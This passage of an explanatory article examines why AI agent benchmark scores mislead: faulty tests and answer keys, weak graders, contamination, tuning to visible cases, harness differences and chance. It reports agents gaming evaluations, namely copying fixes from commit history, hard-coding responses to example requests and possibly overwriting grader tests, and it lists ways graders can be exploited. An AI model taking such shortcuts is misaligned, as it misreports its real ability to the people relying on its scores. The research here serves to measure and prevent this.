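broken tasks. Here N is 731, and 80.3% of that is 587 passes and 144 failures. With the AI agents' count of 200 broken tasks, the model passed at least 56 of them. With the engineers' count of 249, it passed at least 105. These are minimums, because they assume that the model made no mistakes on sound tasks. If it failed one sound task in ten, it passed about 153 of the engineers' 249.

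So an agent can still pass a "broken" task. Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass than it should be. Strict tests reject some correct patches but not all, and a model that has read a lot of code may well choose the same function name as the developer, or find a convention in neighbouring files that leads it there. An agent may also do more than the issue asks and happen to satisfy a wide test. On any of these tasks, it would help the agent to remember the original fix or find a copy in the project's commit history.

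Datacurve's figures seem inconsistent in the same way. If tests reject 24% of correct patches, a flawless agent should score 76%, yet a real model scored 80.3%. Thirty tasks may be too few to represent the whole set. The leading model may also have had fewer of its correct patches rejected than the ten configurations Datacurve tried. The rejection rate depends on how often an agent's correct solutions resemble the developer's, and model makers who want a higher score have a reason to increase that resemblance.

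### Wrong code that passes

Overly lenient tests are harder to find, because a false pass gives nobody a reason to investigate. Several groups have re-examined patches that passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran more of the projects' own tests, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write new ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used human reviewers, first in its *Research Update* (2025) and then in a larger study (2026). The share of these patches that the groups rejected varies enormously with the standard they applied.

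| Second check | Passing patches examined | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's existing tests (Wang and colleagues) | Patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% |
| Additional tests written by language models (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 patches from 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% |
| Project maintainers' decision whether to merge (METR, 2026) | Patches from five models on 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks | About half |
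| Researchers' review against project standards (METR, 2025) | 4 patches from one model | All 4 |

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, which explains the first row. A patch can pass those tests and still break something that another test file covers. When Wang and colleagues ran all the test files, the three agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average.

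Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that none of the developers' tests would catch. For each passing patch, a language model tried to write a test on which the patch and the developer's fix would behave differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 22 that were certainly wrong. Extrapolating, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, and that these patches had raised the agents' scores by about six points.

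One of the wrong patches shows how tests can accept a change that stops a crash without correcting its cause. In sympy, creating a point with the coordinates (1, 2) crashed if the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The error message was about imaginary coordinates, although there were none. The developer corrected the faulty check, but an agent called CodeStory made sympy skip it whenever evaluation was off. That patch stopped the crash and passed the tests, but sympy would then accept a point whose coordinates really were imaginary.

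Yu and colleagues looked further for gaps by having a language model write tests for the lines of code that each fix affected. A model then wrote deliberately faulty variants of the developer's fix that still passed, and more tests to catch them. To avoid rejecting good alternatives, they also generalised tests that depended too closely on the developer's version. The new tests exposed false passes, which lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth. They could strengthen the tests about as often on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that harder tasks don't have better tests.

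The size of the drop depends on whether the new tests are fair, and one of Yu and colleagues' own examples is debatable. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, because the mechanism accepts only text. The original tests used only a text password, and 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. The new test uses a non-text password, such as a whole number, and all 25 fail. A careful programmer might well have included the conversion, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so OpenAI's engineers might have called this a wide test. Adding tests like this one can reduce false passes but risks creating false fails.

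METR's 2025 study examined whether a project could use the code an agent wrote. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib and hypothesis. Maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 runs by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

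Only 4 of those 15 runs had passed the tests. One of the four failed to implement the core of the task correctly, so the tests had accepted wrong code. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch usable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken the maintainers. Because there were only four passing patches and the reviewers came from outside the projects, these results are better treated as a reason to run a larger study than as a measurement of how often tests are wrong.

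In the larger study, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI models. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. It didn't tell them which patches came from models, and asked them to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore expressed every result as a share of the human rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

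After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These figures are rough because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length.

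Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, but not always because the code was wrong. They gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false passes under Zhu and colleagues' definition of outcome validity. Whether a low-quality patch is also a false pass depends on the task. The task in SWE-bench is to resolve an issue, which a clumsy patch can do, but maintainers who have to look after the code for years need more. Someone who reads a score of 60% as "this model can take over 60% of our bug reports" is unknowingly assuming that the passing patches meet the maintainers' standard.

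The models also worked under harder conditions than most human developers, because they had only one attempt, while developers normally revise a pull request after comments. METR thinks better instructions might resolve many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

METR also ran a small check for false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. This result is compatible with OpenAI's count of 82 flawed tasks, though it looks much more favourable to SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't choose the patches at random, and even a random sample of 27 with one false fail would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly one in five. The studies also counted different things. OpenAI asked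 whether a task's tests would reject some correct patch, while METR asked whether they had rejected a correct patch that a model had actually written. A task with unfair tests would not add to METR's count if the model's patch was wrong anyway.

### Faulty keys for the airline tasks

Benchmarks that don't test code have the same problem with their references. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Yao and colleagues wrote τ-bench's references specifically for grading, which was not the original purpose of the tests in SWE-bench.

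The companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers the other 26 tasks and lists what was wrong with those it leaves out. Some answer keys contain plain errors, such as the wrong passenger details. Some tasks are ambiguous, and some request actions that are impossible because the dates have already passed. Other keys require the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight it isn't allowed to cancel or issuing a compensation certificate to a customer who doesn't qualify.

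The highest score among thirteen agents was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones. Including the faulty tasks also made the agents look more similar, narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 51 points to 37.5.

As with SWE-Bench Pro, agents passed some of the faulty tasks. If both rankings cover the same agents and runs, the agent with 58.8% overall scored at most 83.1% on the sound tasks, so it passed at least 32% of its attempts at the faulty ones. Where the answer key contradicts the policy, an agent has to break the policy to pass. For example, if the policy forbids cancelling a flight but the key cancels it, an agent that follows the policy fails.

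## Can an agent score well without the ability being tested?

An agent can score well without the ability being tested if the grader is too weak to notice missing work, the model saw the solutions during training, or the developers tuned the agent to the benchmark's known tasks. A better grader helps only with the first problem. It won't show whether the agent worked out a correct answer or remembered it, or whether it would do as well on other tasks.

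### Graders that accept missing work

Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to look for faults in ten widely used agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, OSWorld and τ-bench. They chose the ten from 17 that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. When they found a possible fault, they designed an experiment to confirm it and measure its effect.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity (whether completing a task reflects the ability being tested) and seven had faults in outcome validity (whether reported success reflects a completed task), so at least four had both. Eight had unacknowledged weaknesses in their design or implementation.

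An agent can pass 19 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline section by doing nothing. In these tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the reference answer is an unchanged database. An agent that sends every customer an empty reply gets full marks on all 19 without looking anything up or applying the policy. Its overall score of 38% is higher than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o.

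Zhu and colleagues discuss this fault under both kinds of validity, and both apply. The task is too easy to complete without knowing the airline's rules, and the grader doesn't check that the agent told the customer about the refusal. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader searches the agent's messages for text copied from the database. An agent that recited the entire database to every customer would also pass those tasks, bringing its total score to 40%.

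The 38% resembles the marks a student can get by guessing in a multiple-choice exam, but subtracting it from a published score wouldn't correct that score, because a real agent can fail these tasks by giving in to the customer. A score of 35% could therefore come mostly from correct refusals or mostly from correct bookings, and only a breakdown by task would show which. The problem is much smaller in τ-bench's shop, where 6% of the tasks are impossible by design.

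SWE-Lancer tests whether agents can add features to software. Agents could change files on the machine where they worked, including the benchmark's own tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could still replace them with tests that always pass and score 100% without completing a single task.

KernelBench tests agents on writing kernels, small programs that perform calculations on graphics chips. Its grader runs each kernel and a correct version on the same random inputs and compares the results. The grader varied the numbers in those inputs but not their shape or arrangement in memory, so a kernel that worked for only one arrangement could pass. An incorrect kernel could also pass if the numbers were poorly chosen. For example, the common function relu returns 0 for any negative number, so a kernel that always returned 0 would look correct if every test number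 were negative. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier project and found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

The error was smaller in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. Its grader checked whether a reply contained the right answer and ignored the rest. For questions with no answer, a model judge accepted an empty reply. Together these faults raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

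The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could reach if it set out to defeat the grader, whereas the 31 points for KernelBench come from kernels that an AI system had written and other researchers had counted as correct.

Zhu and colleagues did most of this work by hand, which is slow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search with a system called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for weak points, and get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. Across ten popular benchmarks covering software, websites, desktop computers and the command line, BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks.

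Wang, Li and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. Five concern poor separation between the agent and the grader:

- the two share an environment;
- the agent can reach the answers;
- the grader runs code that the agent supplied;
- the grader trusts results that the agent could have altered;
- the agent has permissions that the task doesn't require.

The other three concern how the grader judges the work. Its text matching may be too loose, its scoring logic may have gaps, or a model acting as judge may follow instructions the agent hid in its answer.

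The near-perfect scores show what is possible, not what agents usually do. BenchJack had to run each benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test, but it began by studying the grading code in order to defeat it, which agents don't normally do. Also, not all of the 219 flaws can be used to cheat on their own. Unnecessary internet access, for example, is harmless if nothing useful is online, but it can become serious in combination with another flaw.

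### Solutions that the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It matters because people use benchmark scores to predict how an agent will do on other work. A model that has memorized the fix for an old Django bug can pass the task built from that bug, but this won't help it fix a new one.

SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its issues, code and fixes are all public. OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model. The tests for one Django task required a new "edit_only" option, although the issue did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included a note that such an option might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. Because the tests were so narrow, knowing about the option could decide whether the agent passed.

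OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, its description, the developer's fix and the tests. It had 15 turns per task to question the other model. It could reword its questions, change the model's general instructions or write the opening words of the reply, and it could adjust its approach based on earlier replies.

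After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". The questioner knew the solution and might have given too much away in its questions, so a second judge checked every "strong" case for this. OpenAI's researchers then manually reviewed the examples they published.

OpenAI found that, for at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the task's description. It published one example for each model, some more convincing than others.

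GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from the description, which said that Django's login function queried the database even when there was no username. The model named the right file and function and reproduced the new condition word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 placed the condition a few lines earlier than the developer had, where it would reject users whose name is passed under a different label, such as an email address. The model had apparently memorized the condition but not its position. A good programmer could also have guessed much of this fix from the hint.

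When asked about a change to astropy, a library for astronomers, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it. The developer's fix deleted these lines, so they were in the old code that every agent receives with the task. Quoting them proves that the model had seen astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

In the clearest case, Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task, yet it described the bug, wrote out the corrected pattern for checking usernames and gave the line numbers of the change. A model can't deduce these details from an identifier, however well it programs.

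The probe therefore found contamination in models from three companies, but did not show how common it is. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized. It also reported, without figures, that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data. It used the same method on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

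An agent that hasn't memorised a fix may still be able to look it up. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, saw this when it ran SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that agents with an unrestricted command line could find the fix in the project's commit history (the record of all changes to its code) or on the internet. CAIS collected records of runs in which agents had done so, then blocked both sources in its own copy of the benchmark. It did not report how many such runs it found.

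According to VentureBeat, Datacurve concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed by reading the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed, while most other models ignored the history. Datacurve has its own benchmark, DeepSWE, to promote, but the records CAIS collected confirm the shortcut was real.

In June 2026, the month after VentureBeat's report, Artificial Analysis replaced its version of SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the firm made the same switch in its broader Intelligence Index. The timing suggests that the copied solutions played a part, but Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the removal without giving a reason.

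Artificial Analysis has since begun to check for copying. On its command-line tasks, for example, a model judge reads the full record of every run that passed, and the run scores zero if the agent obtained the solution instead of working it out. Agents may still use the internet to install software or read a library's documentation. An agent that searches for the solution keeps its score if it finds nothing and then solves the task itself, but one that finds the reference solution and rewords it still scores zero.

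### Agents tuned to the test

Developers can fit an agent to a benchmark even if its model has never seen a solution. They run the agent, read its failures, and adjust its prompts, tools and rules until the score rises. Some of these changes make the agent better at that kind of work in general, but others help only with the tasks the developers looked at. The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test, a set of tasks that the developers never see while making changes.

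Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that the right tasks to hold out depend on how general the agent is supposed to be. For a customer-service agent, the levels might look like this:

| Claim about the agent | What the test must hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It can handle one kind of task | New instances of that task | Exchanges for customers it hasn't met |
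| It can handle a whole domain | New tasks in that domain | Warranty claims, if developers tuned it on exchanges and returns |
| It can handle any domain | New domains | A bank, if developers tuned it on a shop and an airline |

Suppose the developers of the agent that served Yusuf Rossi add a rule that it must ask for every item before it makes an exchange. The rule will help with any customer who wants an exchange, so the agent should do well on a held-out test with new customers. That would be good evidence that it can handle exchanges, but almost no evidence that it can handle warranty claims, for which the developers have written no such rule. A test with new instances can't detect tuning to a kind of task, because the tuning helps on those instances too.

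*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an AI agent builds and tunes other agents. Its benchmark has 25 tasks. In ten, a coding agent called the builder must create a new agent from a written requirement. In another ten, it adds features to an existing agent, and in the last five, it tries to raise an agent's score on an existing benchmark.

For each of the ten creation tasks, the builder receives the customer's detailed requirements and two example cases. It has up to eight hours and ten submissions. After each submission, it gets only a score and feedback on the two examples. The evaluators then freeze the finished agent and run it on six cases the builder has never seen. A model judge scores the results from 0 to 100 against a list of criteria derived from the requirements. If the agent crashes, runs out of time or delivers nothing readable, it scores zero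 on that case.

One creation task is to build an agent that translates scientific papers and displays the original beside the translation. In an example case, the agent must translate a paper from English into Chinese, and the paper has one scanned page and one landscape page. In an unseen case, it must translate a two-column paper into Japanese, and one paragraph runs over a page break. The requirement covers both cases, so a builder that read it carefully would have known to prepare for either.

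Wang, Qian and colleagues tested five models as builders in 50 creation runs. The finished agents averaged 11.2 on the unseen cases, and 20 of them scored zero. In 11 of the runs, the builder had reached at least 90 on the visible examples by the end of development, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

The most extreme case was an agent for analysing databases, built by the small model Qwen3.6. Over ten rounds, its score on the two examples rose from 38 to 99 before ending at 96. The agent had 2,073 lines of code and never called a language model. It looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written in advance for each. On five of the six unseen cases, it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise the request, and on the sixth it looked for a table that didn't exist.

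Few of the failures were so blatant, and the drop from over 90 to 9.9 partly reflects causes other than tuning. The unseen cases deliberately test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so some agents lacked a feature that the examples had never prompted the builder to try. Across the creation tasks, 58% of the recorded attempts at unseen cases scored zero before they reached the judge, nearly all because of an error or a timeout. When Wang, Qian and colleagues gave a newer builder's agents two and a half times as long for each case, no attempt timed out, but the gap remained. Their last score on the visible examples averaged 70.3, compared with 31.5 on unseen cases.

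The five optimisation tasks allow a fairer comparison because their visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. The builder starts with a working agent and has five rounds to improve it. Over 25 runs, the versions that the evaluators froze gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones, so about a seventh of the improvement carried over. This is the mildest test in the table above, since the unseen cases are only new instances.

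Inspection of the finished agents showed that in 14 of the 25 runs, the builder had fitted its agent to the visible cases, which helps to explain the loss. On PinchBench, a set of office and research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for each category of task it had seen and used keywords to choose between them. This raised the agent's score by 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lowered it by 15.1 on the others.

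Luck also contributed to the 13.1 points. The evaluators froze whichever version had scored highest on 10 to 50 visible cases, and the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version was at most one case ahead of the next best. Repeated measurements of the same starting agent also varied widely, especially on PinchBench, so the result of any single run is uncertain.

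Builders still needed some examples to produce a working agent, even though an agent's score on those examples was a poor guide to how it would do on other cases. In a smaller experiment on the translation task, agents built with no examples all scored zero on unseen cases, while those built with two averaged 34.3. Adding two more examples brought no further improvement.

### From a possible shortcut to an inflated score

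AgentSWE measured the same agents on visible and unseen cases, so it could show how much too high the visible score was. Most published scores come without this comparison. Finding a weakness in a benchmark shows only that someone could inflate a score.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a shortcut inflates a score only if the benchmark exposes it, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. The score is not inflated if an agent opens a file it was not supposed to see but ignores the contents, or if it copies exposed answers but gets no marks for them. An agent can also get credit without looking for a shortcut, as in τ-bench, where it can get credit for doing nothing.

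They measure the effect on a task as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Calculating G requires a second run with the shortcut closed, or some other credible estimate of what the agent would have scored honestly.

Shao, Chen and colleagues had a model judge review the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and checked its conclusions against what the agent had done, what it had submitted and what the grader had credited. They report evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking (gaining credit without the intended ability) in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the gap was between 0.45 and 1.00, but these gaps can't be applied to every score on a leaderboard because they come only from cases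 with a shortcut.

Whether a run counts as reward hacking can also depend on what the benchmark claims to measure. One AutoLab task asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best design, which has 60 comparisons, is publicly documented. An agent submitted it and got full credit, with no sign in the record that it had searched for a design itself. An engineer who needed a sorting network would be right to do the same. The score is misleading only if readers take it as evidence that the agent can discover such designs.

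For a whole benchmark, the inflation depends on how many tasks the agent could have solved honestly. Let c be the share of all tasks that it passed by using a shortcut, and p the share of those that it would have passed anyway. Then the score is too high by

c(1 − p).

IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, shows how much p can matter. Its developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang, Li and colleagues, it had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history. That makes c about 20%, so counting the copied answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%. The corrected score was 76.2%, about five points below the original. If nothing else changed between the two measurements, p was about three quarters, so the model could have solved most of the tasks whose answers it copied.

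For the Claude models that Datacurve reviewed, c was just over 12% but p is unknown, so the shortcut could have added anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points to their scores on those runs. For contamination, even c is unknown, because OpenAI's probe tested whether models could recall a solution when questioned, not how often they relied on one while solving a task.

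## Why does the same model get different scores on the same benchmark?

A model can get very different scores on the same tasks even if it takes no shortcuts and has never seen the solutions. One evaluator may have given it a better harness than another, or it may have been lucky. A website it had to use may have changed since the last test. Readers often can't tell why the scores differ, because the people who published them left out the settings they used.

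### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games. On each turn, the agent receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but no rules and no stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes on each level, relative to a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

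*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

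OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. The official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI then turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

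Other researchers got a much higher score with the same model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Part of the gain came from giving Sol a second attempt, with more reasoning effort, at every game where it scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

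The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, rules out harnesses made for it. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. This rule would presumably exclude Schema and allow the provider adapter.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results from September 2026 for the semi-private games, with the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars:

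| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 60 points at medium effort. Effort had a large effect on the score with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct for the harness.

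The adapter score is the better guide for a company that plans to use the model through OpenAI's service, where these memory features are available. The standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% there and 97.5% with an adapter. But the same conditions may not suit every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it puts them at a disadvantage. Schema's result instead measures how far a determined team can get with a given model on this kind of game.

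Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on Astra's 99.9%. Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games two months earlier, but with the official harness. It is fairer to compare Sol's score with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

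### Chance

Keeping the better of two attempts, as Zeng and colleagues did, raises a score even if the second attempt is no better on average. Agents rarely do the same thing twice, because models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but Chen (2026) found in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that identical requests still led to different sequences of actions at temperature zero. In a long task, a small early difference, such as which file the agent opens first, can affect everything that follows.

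Two measures describe how an agent does over repeated attempts:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent has a probability p of completing a particular task, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. Since nobody knows p, evaluators run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. They then estimate

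pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the runs, and 15 of these groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures every group of four must include a success. It is tempting to calculate pass^4 as (6/8)⁴, which gives 0.32, but that method comes out too high on average.

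These measures can separate agents with the same average score. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. Another always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 60% chance on the rest. Both average 80%, but their values of pass^4 are

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 and (1⁴ + 0.6⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.56.

The second agent is more reliable because its failures all fall on the same half of the tasks. The first agent scores slightly higher on pass@4, with 0.998 against the second agent's 0.987.

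The choice of measure depends on whether a failed attempt can be discarded. If a programmer can test four patches and keep one that works, pass@4 is the relevant number. A customer-service agent that cancels the wrong flight can't discard the mistake and try again, so pass^k is more informative.

Princeton's HAL (the Holistic Agent Leaderboard) reports the outcome consistency of thirteen agents on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. This appears to be the share of tasks on which every attempt had the same result, since all thirteen values correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 26. In March 2026 the most accurate agent averaged 83.1% accuracy and had a consistency of 0.77. Another averaged 78.5% and had a consistency of 0.50.

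If so, the first agent's results varied on only 6 tasks and the second agent's on 13. The first agent's average score is equivalent to passing 21.6 tasks. Fewer than 6 of those can come from the variable tasks, so it must have passed at least 16 tasks (62%) on every attempt. The second agent can have passed at most 13 (50%) every time, although the two agents' average scores were less than five points apart.

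An agent can have high consistency because it keeps failing the same tasks. This was true of an agent with 32.1% accuracy, whose consistency of 0.69 was higher than that of the agent that averaged 78.5%. The number of tasks matters too. With 26 tasks, each one is worth 3.8 points in a single run, so a lead of two or three points in average score could easily be luck.

### Changes in the environment

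Repeating the runs won't help if the environment has changed since an earlier test. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's Chrome score by 28 points, the largest drop those tasks could cause. An agent tested before and after the changes could therefore have scored that much lower the second time without becoming any worse. Anyone who compared a new model's result with an older model's published score would have underestimated the new model.

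By September 2026, companies were reporting scores on OSWorld 2.0. A new version can replace tasks that no longer work, but any task that relies on a live website can still break.

Evaluators can instead give agents frozen copies of the sites. Every agent then sees the same pages, and an evaluator can repeat the test a year later. But frozen copies can't test whether an agent can cope with changes it would meet in ordinary use, such as a new checkout page, or find current information, such as today's train times. Live sites can, but the correct answer may be different tomorrow, and the agent may find the benchmark's solutions online.

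*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching network rules to the task. In a closed environment, evaluators should allow access only to approved addresses. On the live web, they should record the date of each task and every source the agent retrieved. With these records, someone can later discover that a change to a website, or a solution found online, affected the score.

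Even a frozen copy of an environment can change without anyone noticing. Evaluators often download the environment as a software image, using a label such as "latest". Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) point out in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that a benchmark's maintainers can later attach the same label to a different image. Someone who follows OSWorld's instructions a year from now may therefore get a different environment. A digest, a code computed from the image's contents, would identify the exact version, but none of the eight agent benchmarks that Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined provided one.

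### Settings that nobody reported

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still didn't know which score to cite. The two reports had used different harnesses, one of which had changed in the meantime.

They then checked how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose about their own evaluations. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced static ones, in which a model answers without acting in an environment. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas: the version of the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static papers 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. None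 of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the decisions are debatable. MBPP, a static coding benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used for training. The SWE-bench paper also reports training computation but got 0 for cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers average less partly because of the harness, an area that doesn't apply to static benchmarks. Their table contradicts this, since the agent average without the harness is 0.36.

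The agent papers still score lower overall when cost and harness are excluded, averaging 0.48 against 0.71 for the static papers. They report model settings just as well, but are worse at identifying the exact version of the benchmark and at counting the kinds of failure. A low score shows only that a paper left out details, and the experiment itself may have been sound.

Companies' announcements can also give different scores for the same model. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published within about a week. Anthropic and Google both gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, but Google had copied Anthropic's score. Meta gave it 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Both companies ranked Opus 5 higher, but their scores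 differ too much for a reader to quote a single figure for either model.

Even a complete list of settings may not explain a score if the harness has a bug. Chen tested four agents on 30 of τ-bench's shop tasks. Six models played the customer, each in both English and Chinese, and Chen ran every combination three times, for 4,320 runs in total. The agents appeared to succeed in 94.3% of them.

The error arose from how τ-bench's grading function determines the correct end state. It records the state of the agent's database, resets the database, and runs the reference actions on it. The function returns the right verdict but leaves the reference solution in the database. Chen's harness graded each run separately after the conversation ended, when the database already held that solution. The grader was comparing the reference with itself, so an agent that said goodbye without doing anything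 passed the database check.

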